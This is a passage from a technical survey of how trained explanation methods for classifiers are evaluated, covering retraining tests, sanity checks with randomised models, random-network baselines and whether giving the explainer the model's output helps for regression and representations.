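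A new predictor avoids that problem but may use features that the black box ignores. It can also read the mask. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) separates the two sources of information. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked image, then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C\mid x').$$

The first two terms on the right, for the visible pixels and the mask, match the earlier analysis of MEED's adversary, and the test is supposed to measure only the first. The third term is the information the mask would add once the masked image is known, and it is zero when blanks show exactly where the mask is. Suppose the pixels reveal nothing about the class and the mask reveals 1 bit. With visible blanks, the score is the full 1 bit. If the filling hides the mask completely, the last two terms cancel and the score is zero. The paper's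 method, ROAD, fills each hidden pixel with an estimate based on its neighbours plus a little noise. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) says this effectively removes the mask's information.

The best-known retraining test is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It deletes the features that an explanation method scores highest from every input, retrains the model and measures how far accuracy falls. Many popular explanation methods did no better than random deletion on this test. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) attribute these results to a flaw in the test, which leaves features with negative scores in place.

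Suppose a method removes the praise from positive film reviews and the criticism from negative ones. A model retrained on what remains can learn that criticism now marks a positive review and praise a negative one, and be as accurate as before. The method would then get the worst possible score even though it found the supporting words perfectly. This may partly explain why a new predictor recovered 81.83 percent of labels from the words MEED left out, while the black box kept its label on only 59.05 percent.

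Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring features and deleting the rest. They retrain only the model's last layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the usual training time, which makes retraining about 100 times faster. They tested three gradient methods on three image datasets. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random with 90 percent of the features removed. When they kept the top features instead, Integrated Gradients came first every time, as they had expected from theory.

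Cai and colleagues take that agreement with theory as evidence that their test works. But when Integrated Gradients did hardly better than random on Swin, a vision transformer, they blamed the method. Without known relevant features, it is hard to be sure whether the test or the method is at fault. Tests that keep the top features can also give high scores to masks that encode the label. MEED without its adversary scored slightly higher on a test of this kind than the full version did, even though its masks were probably encoding the label.

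### Training an explainer on the test

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* accepts the insertion and deletion tests and trains an explainer, Ra-NEM, to do well on them. At each training step, Ra-NEM draws a random number $k$, adds random noise to its pixel scores and keeps the $k$ highest. The reward is the classifier's probability for its original class. Because $k$ varies, training covers the whole test curve. Ra-NEM selects all $k$ pixels with a single sort, whereas L2X needs a separate draw for each feature, so Ra-NEM is practical for large images.

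The researchers scored each method on 1,000 photographs by subtracting its deletion score from its insertion score. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 over four classifiers and took 0.004 seconds per image. RISE, which runs the classifier on many randomly masked copies of an image, averaged 0.422 and took 12.8 seconds. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, an older network. The researchers say this is because Ra-NEM only predicts which pixels matter and doesn't check its prediction against the classifier, so it sometimes marks the wrong area.

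Like LTX, Ra-NEM scores well without receiving the classifier's output, although its explainer takes as input the hidden states from which the classifier computes that output. Its reward favours overstatement, as Dabkowski and Gal's loss does.

The scores depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. On one classifier, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with black pixels and 0.261 with blurred ones, but it stayed ahead of RISE and Integrated Gradients either way. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the choice of replacement changed the ranking of the methods as well as their scores.

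Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised the insertion test without restraint by adjusting a separate set of masks for every image. This produced the highest insertion scores of any method they tested, but the maps were noisy and fragmented, and the same procedure could make a classifier predict the target class for an entirely black input.

They then checked whether the high scores came from the same internal features as the original prediction. On the complete image, they switched off channels in one of the classifier's last layers, each time choosing the one whose removal hurt the prediction most, until the class's probability had fallen by half. With those channels still off, they repeated the insertion test. The optimised masks kept about 80 percent of their score, so the classifier was mostly using other features to reach the same answer. Zhang and McMillan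 reduced the problem by blocking any change to the masks that would push the classifier's hidden states further from their values on the complete image. Both the check and the remedy need access to those hidden states, so neither works on a true black box.

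## Do these explainers pass sanity checks, and what does a pass show?

An explainer can reach high fidelity by choosing words that agree with a prediction, even if the black box ignored them. A sanity check tests whether the explanations depend on the model at all. Researchers alter the model so drastically that its explanations ought to change, then measure whether they do. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two such checks, and Liang and colleagues applied both to MEED.

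### Random weights and shuffled labels

In one check, Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, working from the last layer back towards the first, and compared each new explanation with the original. They also tried randomising a single layer while leaving the others trained. For a model as simple as $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights always produce a new explanation. This isn't guaranteed for large networks and more elaborate methods.

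In the other check, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it fitted more than 95 percent of them. The network could do this only by memorising the labels, so it did no better than guessing on new images. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a method highlights the same regions after the shuffle, it wasn't explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

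Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. Its maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using a model.

Gradient × Input gave a mixed result. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in its maps after randomising several blocks of layers, and ranking the pixels by absolute score gave much the same order as before. When they kept the plus and minus signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. MEED's warm start uses the absolute scores, which changed less. In images of handwritten digits, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are also zero for any model.

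### About one word in ten

Liang and colleagues ran both checks on IMDB reviews. They compared the masks from before and after randomisation using the cosine, which for two masks with $k$ ones each is just the share of words in common:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} = \frac{\text{words in both masks}}{k}.$$

With random weights, 9.39 percent of the words in the mask stayed the same, and with shuffled labels, 10.25 percent did. This is about one word in each ten-word mask. The paper concludes that MEED's explanations depend on the model and are therefore valid.

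Two unrelated masks share some words by chance. If each keeps $k$ of $d$ words at random, each word in the first mask has a $k/d$ chance of being in the second. The masks then share $k \times k/d$ words on average, and dividing by $k$ gives an expected cosine of $k/d$.

The right value of $d$ is not obvious. Liang and colleagues followed Chen and colleagues' design for the black box. That design used 400 word positions, but the average review fills only 231. An explainer may also skip words like "the" and "of", which leaves fewer candidates. The last row of the table assumes $d = 100$.

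| Each mask picks ten words at random from | Expected overlap |
|---|---|
| All 400 positions | 2.5% |
| The 231 words of an average review | 4.3% |
| 100 words that aren't filler | 10.0% |

Short reviews also raise the average expected overlap above the expected overlap for a review of average length. For example, a 100-word review and a 362-word review average 231 words, but their expected overlaps are 10 and 2.8 percent, which average 6.4 percent.

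MEED's scores are therefore close to what two unrelated explainers would get if both avoided filler words. This is good evidence that MEED doesn't highlight the same words for every model, but not evidence that the words it originally highlighted were the right ones.

Liang and colleagues don't report a useful control, which is the overlap between two explainers trained for the same, unaltered black box from different random starting points. If those two shared nine words in ten, an overlap of only one in ten after the model was altered would clearly be due to the alteration, but if they shared only two in ten, most of the difference would have appeared without it.

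### Rerunning the explainer or retraining it

Liang and colleagues argued that output feedback would make masks depend more on the model. Their sanity scores can't confirm this, because the paper reports no such scores for MEED without the output, or for L2X and VIBI, whose explainers never receive the output. The paper also doesn't say whether, after altering the black box, they kept the trained explainer and gave it the altered model's outputs or trained a new one.

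| After the black box changes | Explainer that receives only the text | Explainer that also receives the output |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the old explainer | Its mask can't change | Its mask can change because the output changed |
| Train a new explainer | Its mask can change | Its mask can change |

If the old explainer was rerun, the comparison would be unfair to L2X, because its masks would overlap 100 percent with the originals, however well they explained the original model. An explainer that only picked ten positive or ten negative words to match the output would change its masks without having learned anything about the model, so a change would show only that the explainer uses the output.

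The scores suggest that Liang and colleagues retrained. A model trained on shuffled labels should agree with the original model on about half of all reviews, by chance. The word-picking explainer would keep all ten words on those reviews and none on the others, for an average overlap of 50 percent. MEED's overlap was 10.25 percent. (This isn't conclusive, because MEED's explainer receives probabilities, and the altered model's probabilities may have been unlike any in its training.)

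If MEED's explainer was retrained, it didn't need output feedback to pass. A new black box also leads to a new explainer in L2X, because L2X's training uses the black box's outputs as the predictor's targets.

Retraining may even make the check too easy to pass. A classifier with random weights might give every review a probability close to 51 percent. The predictor can learn that number without any words, so every selection has the same loss and training doesn't favor any of them. The explainer's masks are then more or less arbitrary and overlap very little with the old ones, so almost any explainer trained from scratch should pass.

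### Tests of other trained explainers

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, tested a trained explainer and stated their procedure. Their Readout Bottleneck is a small network that takes an image classifier's hidden states and determines how much noise to add at each point of one layer. It is trained to add as much noise as possible while the classifier still gives the right answer, so the regions left with little noise are the important ones.

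When they randomised the classifier's last layer, the similarity between the old and new maps fell by about 0.4 on a scale where identical maps score 1. They had not retrained the explainer, so the maps could change only because its input had changed. They warn that, without retraining, its results are "of limited expressiveness". They left another method, PatternAttribution, out of the test because they would have had to re-estimate its learned parts for every randomised model.

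Their other method, the Per-Sample Bottleneck, avoids the problem because it has no trained explainer. Instead, it fits the noise separately for each image by running the current classifier.

LTX falls in between, because it trains an explainer in advance and then adjusts it for up to 25 steps on each new image. Barkan and colleagues report no randomisation test, and it isn't clear how one should work. If a tester kept the trained explainer, the extra steps could adapt the mask to the randomised classifier. But if those steps brought no improvement, LTX would return the unadjusted mask, which would be the same as before randomisation.

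Retraining LTX from the beginning has a different drawback. Its explainer starts as a copy of the classifier, so randomising the classifier also randomises the explainer's starting weights. The masks might then change because the explainer could no longer recognise objects, regardless of which pixels the randomised classifier used.

### When an explanation should stay the same

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their explanations change under randomisation. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did poorly on the randomisation check but was clearly better at finding regions whose removal affected the prediction than three gradient methods that did well on the check, including plain gradients.

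They trace part of this conflict to noise. The usual similarity measure depends on how two maps vary together, and maps of unrelated noise don't vary together, so they get nearly the best possible score. The same applies to word masks. A program that picked a new random set of ten words from a review each time would have an expected overlap of about 4.3 percent on an average review, which is a better score than MEED's by this measure.

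The rest of the conflict comes from the randomisation itself. Binder and colleagues write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers and $g$ is the upper layers that the tester randomises. If $\phi$ ignores a feature, no choice of $g$ can make $f$ depend on it. Suppose the first layer of the bank's network gives the euro column a weight of zero. Randomising the last layer can't make the network use euros, so a correct explanation leaves them out both before and after randomisation.

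Some networks also have connections that carry values past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, an image classifier with such connections, the outputs were still strongly correlated with the original ones after a layer was randomised. An accurate explanation should therefore stay much the same rather than change completely.

The choice of images also affects the result. If a photograph contains a single object on a plain background, even very different models may depend on the same pixels. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a test with two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape. One model learned to name the digit and another the shape, so their correct maps had to differ. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed, so Guided Backpropagation's earlier failure doesn't prove that it ignores the model. Film reviews may have the same weakness as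 photographs of single objects, since most sentiment classifiers probably rely on many of the same words.

### Random networks as a baseline

In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found "activity" related to the people's emotions because they had left out a standard statistical correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar false positives. In one demonstration, a simple classifier used the hidden states of a language model with random weights to predict the sentiment of IMDB sentences better than chance.

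The paper recommends running the entire analysis on randomised networks and checking whether the result for the trained network stands out. If the trained network scores higher than all of $B$ random ones, the probability of this happening by chance is $1/(B+1)$. With twenty random networks, this probability is 1 in 21, just below the usual 5 percent threshold.

This check could expose a misleading fidelity score. If a random classifier labels every review "positive", it will probably give almost any ten words the same label, so an explainer could reach nearly 100 percent fidelity even though there is nothing to explain. An explainer's fidelity to a trained classifier is more informative when compared with that baseline.

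Most methods need little compute to analyse a random network, but a trained explainer has to be retrained for each one. The vision explainer took 4.5 hours to train on four GPUs, so twenty repetitions would take 90 hours.

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) applied a sanity check to the methods used to score explanations. These explanations describe a classifier through "concepts", which are directions in its hidden states, each with an importance score. Researchers judge such an explanation by trying to reconstruct the classifier's output from it. Kumar and Ahuja started with a perfect explanation, taken directly from the classifier's last layer, and randomised the importance scores, then the concepts as well. A sound scoring method should give the explanation a lower score after each change.

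The table shows how often the reconstructed output had the same top class as the classifier.

| Scoring method | Perfect explanation | Random importance scores | Random concepts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SHAP-Eval, which trains a new network | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE-Eval | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF, Kumar and Ahuja's own | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

C-SHAP-Eval, which trains a network with a million parameters to do the reconstruction, scored random concepts far above perfect ones, probably because the network did most of the reconstruction itself. SURF has no parameters to train. ICE-Eval ignores the importance scores, so randomising them did not change its results.

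Even with SURF, the top class hardly changed when the importance scores were random, although an error measure covering all the classes rose from 0 to 0.86 on a scale of 0 to 1. This casts doubt on MEED's fidelity scores, which count only the top class and in some cases come from a newly trained predictor. Liang and colleagues report no baseline of ten randomly chosen words, which could have tested those scores.

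### Two models with the same outputs

Randomising a model changes both its outputs and the features it uses, so either could cause the explainer's mask to change. A better test would change the features the model uses while keeping its outputs the same.

One sanity check prints every film review twice and builds two models from a single trained classifier. Model A reads only the first copy, and model B reads only the second, so they give identical outputs on every doubled review. The explainer's score is the share of its selected words that come from the copy the model reads. A perfect explainer scores 100 percent. One that can't distinguish the models averages 50 percent across the two, because every word that is right for A is wrong for B.

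L2X and VIBI would average 50 percent, as would MEED without its warm start. They run the black box only on complete inputs, and here those inputs and outputs are the same for both models. From the same random starting point, training would produce the same explainer twice. Output feedback can't help, because the output is the same too. (The warm start could help, since the gradients are zero for the copy that the model ignores.)

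LIME and CXPlain could pass because they run the model on altered inputs, and hiding words in the first copy can change A's output but never B's. An explainer that reads the model's weights could also pass.

The doubled reviews can show that output feedback is no substitute for access to the model, but not whether it helps in easier cases. A tester could check this by replacing the second copy with a different review that has the same true label. If the classifier is 88.6 percent accurate, like the one in the MEED study, and its errors on the two reviews are independent, A and B will disagree on about 20 percent of pairs. The training data then show which review the model reads, so even L2X has a chance of passing.

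A developcould train MEED on these pairs with and without the output, and compare what share of the chosen words comes from the right review in each case. An explainer that only picked words to match the output could take them from either review, so its share would stay near 50 percent even if its fidelity was high.

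## Does the output help when the model predicts numbers or representations?

Liang and colleagues expected output feedback to help most in regression, where a model predicts a number such as a house price, and in representation learning, where it turns an input into a long list of numbers for other models to use. They didn't elaborate, but the likely reason is that these outputs carry more information than a class. A choice between two equally likely classes carries 1 bit of information, while a choice among 1,000 equally likely prices carries about 10. A list of 512 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 16,384 bits.

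The MEED experiments don't test whether the output helps when the model predicts numbers or representations, because all five tasks have two classes. MEED could handle regression with a squared-error loss in place of cross-entropy. The adversary used on IMDB would need to be adapted, because it pushes towards the wrong label, and a numeric output such as a price has no opposite value to push towards.

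### When a number helps more than a class

Suppose a black box has ten inputs, each a random number between −1 and 1, and returns one of them according to a complicated rule. If the output is 0.37 and only the fourth input is 0.37, an explainer that receives the output can select the fourth input without learning the rule. If the black box reports only whether the number is positive, about half of the inputs have the right sign, and the explainer has to learn the rule or guess. (A complete explanation would also show any inputs the rule depends on, and the output doesn't reveal those.)

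If a black box predicts a house's price by adding amounts for its area, age and location, a total of $400,000 doesn't show which amount was largest. A deterministic model's input determines its output, so providing the output only saves the explainer from computing it. A richer output should therefore help if it is hard to compute and also points to particular features.

Regression also exposes a limit of masks. *MEGAN* (2022) points out that a single set of importance scores doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted number. For example, a MEED mask could keep one feature that added $20,000 to a price and another that subtracted $20,000, and the two would look the same. MEGAN's network, which processes graphs, produces several explanations at once to separate positive effects from negative ones.

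Later work on trained explainers hasn't shown whether the output helps when the model predicts numbers or representations. *Hide&Seek* notes that regression would only require a squared-error loss, but its experiments use classification with two or four classes, and its explainer never receives the output. Schinagl and colleagues also designed their explainer for classifiers, with the probability of one class as its target.

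### What it means to explain a representation

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a list of numbers called a representation, or embedding. SimCLR, for example, learns from unlabelled photographs by giving two altered copies of the same picture similar representations. Nobody decides what each number in a representation should mean. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* that someone using an encoder has no obvious number to ask about, whereas someone using a classifier can ask about a class.

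Most explanation methods need a single number as their target. One option is the similarity between the representation of the full input, $f(x)$, and that of the masked input, $f(x_M)$:

$$\cos\bigl(f(x), f(x_M)\bigr) = \frac{f(x)\cdot f(x_M)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(x_M)\rVert}.$$

Crabbé and van der Schaar use only the numerator of cosine similarity, the dot product. For example, an encoder might return its two inputs unchanged, here (3, 4). Hiding the second input leaves (3, 0), which has a dot product of 9 with the full representation and a cosine of 0.6. Hiding the first leaves (0, 4), with a dot product of 16 and a cosine of 0.8. The dot products add up to 25, the squared length of the full representation. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that scores from methods like SHAP also add up this way, apart from a constant. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so it stays at 1 if masking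 halves every number in the representation.

Another target is a single dimension, $f_j(x_M)$. Crabbé and van der Schaar tried this on encoders trained to encourage each dimension to capture a separate property, such as a shape's position or size. The explanations were still hard to interpret, and those for different dimensions often highlighted the same pixels. This overlap makes sense because a shape's edges reveal both its position and its size.

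The target can also be a direction that a later task uses, $w \cdot f(x_M)$, where $w$ is a list of weights. The weights might come from a classifier trained on the representations. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, instead get them from examples:

$$w = \text{average of } \frac{f(x^c)}{\lVert f(x^c)\rVert} \;-\; \text{average of } \frac{f(x^v)}{\lVert f(x^v)\rVert}.$$

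Here $x^c$ are examples of interest, such as abnormal X-rays, and $x^v$ are examples for contrast. $f(x_M)$ is also divided by its length. The explanation then shows what makes an X-ray resemble the abnormal ones more than the contrast examples.

The choice of target can matter a lot. Lin and colleagues ran the insertion test on bone X-rays, measuring the probability of the correct group. With Integrated Gradients, their target scored 0.807 and similarity to the X-ray itself scored 0.631. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, similarity to the photograph itself scored slightly higher than their target, 0.403 to 0.386. Their target had an advantage in both tests because it used 100 examples from the group whose probability the test measured.

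A target can also compare two inputs. *HiLRP* (2026) explains the cosine between the representations of a photograph and its mirror image. Scaling a representation doesn't change the cosine, so its Gradient × Input scores sum to zero. For example, if the representations are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and each dimension contributes equally to the dot product, but Gradient × Input gives the two dimensions of (3, 4) scores of 0.13 and −0.13. *HiLRP* corrects this by treating the lengths of the representations as constants, which gives each dimension a score of 0.48.

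When both inputs can vary, scoring their features separately isn't enough. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) explains that similarity depends on pairs of features. The word "bank" in one sentence may matter only if the other sentence mentions a loan. Two 20-word sentences would need 400 scores, one for each pairing of a word in the first with a word in the second.

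### Methods that use the representation only as a target

*RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) needs no trained explainer. It masks a photograph in 3,000 random ways and runs the encoder on each version. To score a pixel, it multiplies the cosine similarity between the masked and original photographs' representations by the pixel's mask value, then averages over all the masks. The paper says that 3,000 masks keep the error in a score below 0.01 with 99 percent probability, but its formula requires about 26,500 masks for that. With 3,000, the formula guarantees an error below 0.03 with the same probability.

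For a SimCLR encoder, RELAX's highest-scoring pixel was on a labelled object in 68.7 percent of photographs from a standard collection, compared with 60.1 percent for the best gradient method. Thirteen people picked their preferred explanation for each of ten photographs, and 79 of the 130 votes went to RELAX. Neither result shows that the encoder relied on those pixels, since people may prefer highlights that cover an object.

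Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their scores more directly by hiding the highest-scoring pixels, which moved the representation much further than hiding random pixels did. They also compared explanations for four encoders of handwritten digits, three trained to reconstruct, denoise or fill in images and one taken from a classifier. The correlations between the encoders' explanations ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, which suggests the explanations depend on the encoder. Their table doesn't compare two encoders trained for the same task, so part of the difference could come from random starting weights.

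*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) uses about 1,000 masks to explain the distance between two images, or between an image and a caption. Needing so many masks is a good reason to train an explainer, but none of these methods does, so they provide no evidence on whether an explainer benefits from receiving the representation. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) does train a network to produce masks. Part of its loss is the squared difference between the masked and unmasked representations, so here too the representation serves as a target.

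### One explainer for many tasks

The closest test is in *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which explains networks that process graphs, such as molecules, where the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. An encoder turns each molecule into a representation, and small networks use it to predict properties. The paper's explainer, TAGE, trains once, without information about the properties, whereas PGExplainer, an earlier trained explainer, needs separate training for each property.

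For each bond, TAGE receives the encoder's representations of the two atoms, plus a list of weights $p$ that specifies which dimensions of the molecule's representation to explain. Training draws $p$ at random and aims to maximise

$$I\bigl(p \otimes f(G);\; p \otimes f(G_S)\bigr),$$

where $G$ is the molecule, $G_S$ is the part that the explainer keeps, and $\otimes$ multiplies the two lists number by number. In practice, the loss rewards the explainer when the representation of the kept part matches its own molecule's better than it matches those of other molecules. To explain a prediction later, a user sets $p$ to the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to the representation, keeping only the positive values.

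The table shows how far the probability of the predicted class fell when Xie and colleagues removed the highest-scoring bonds. A larger fall is better.

| Property | PGExplainer trained for it | PGExplainer trained for other properties (average) | TAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the enzyme BACE-1 | 0.252 | −0.04 | 0.378 |
| Inhibits HIV | 0.473 | −0.02 | 0.595 |
| Crosses the blood–brain barrier | 0.182 | −0.10 | 0.193 |
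| Causes side effects | 0.444 | 0.00 | 0.521 |

TAGE had been trained on a separate collection of two million molecules, but it also led on all four properties when trained on the same molecules as PGExplainer. Xie and colleagues estimate that explaining 121 predicted protein functions would take 0.83 days with TAGE and 10.7 days with PGExplainer.

These results support giving the explainer a richer training target more than giving it a richer input. Both explainers receive the atoms' representations, but PGExplainer is trained to preserve a prediction, while TAGE is trained to preserve the representation used to make it. Xie and colleagues argue that this gives TAGE a stronger training signal, because very different representations can lead to the same prediction.

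PGExplainer may also have trained badly. In a test on fraud in an online shop, the version trained on sellers scored only 0.32 on sellers, lower than the 0.55 scored by the version trained on buyers. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that some newer implementations of PGExplainer match TAGE's almost perfect score on artificial graphs where the important edges are known.

When TAGE explains a single node, such as one protein in a network, it also receives that node's representation, which is the output it has to explain. Xie and colleagues don't test a version without this output feedback. The explainer needs some way to identify the node, and they note that any other representation that identifies it would also work.

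*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) applies a similar idea to photographs. It uses CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space, so the text representation of a class can serve as a direction. The researchers trained an explainer on ImageNet and moved it to ten other tasks by swapping in the new classes' text representations. On all four measures, its explanations were on average closer to the reference explanations than those of a model without this training. The text representations, like $p$, specify the question and not the model's answer, so they aren't output feedback.

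### A richer output gives the explainer more to encode

Suppose a black box rates film reviews from 0 to 1, and the explainer may show one of 400 word positions. To convey a rating of 0.37, it could show position 148, because 148/400 is 0.37, regardless of which word is there. A predictor trained alongside the explainer could learn to recover the rating from the position to within about 0.001. The choice of position can convey up to 8.6 bits about the rating, while a positive-or-negative label would contain at most 1 bit to convey.

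A representation provides far more information and may nearly determine the input. For instance, researchers have trained networks to reconstruct a text from a language model's hidden states. Fifteen bits are enough to give each of the 25,000 IMDB training reviews its own mask, and a choice of ten word positions can convey far more. A large enough predictor could then memorise which representation belongs to which mask. Memorisation would fail on new reviews, but a coarser code for features such as genre and tone might work on those too.

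Output feedback makes such codes easier to learn, as it does with labels. The setting where Liang and colleagues expected this feedback to help most is therefore also where it most rewards encoding. TAGE avoids much of this risk by running the frozen encoder on the kept part of the graph instead of training a new predictor.

### An experiment that would test the claim

Camburu and colleagues' beer-review networks would suit a test of regression too, because they predict a rating from 0 to 1. A tester could train four versions of MEED's explainer that differ only in what they receive along with the review:

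| Extra input | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline |
| Whether the rating is above the median | Equivalent to a two-class output |
| The rating itself | Regression output |
| The rating of a different review | Check on the effect of the larger network |

All four versions would train with a predictor that learns only from random masks and has the exact rating as its target. If Liang and colleagues are right, the version that receives the exact rating should rank irrelevant words above relevant ones less often than the version that receives the two-class output. This advantage should shrink with larger explainers, which can infer the rating themselves.

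For representations, the tester could place two photographs side by side and build an encoder that represents only one of them, with a rule that varies the side from pair to pair. The tester would then measure the share of the explainer's selected pixels that fall in the encoded photograph. If both photographs show dogs, the class "dog" doesn't identify which one was encoded, but the full representation could. Training each explainer twice, once to preserve the class and once to preserve the representation, would separate the benefit of a richer input from that of a richer target.
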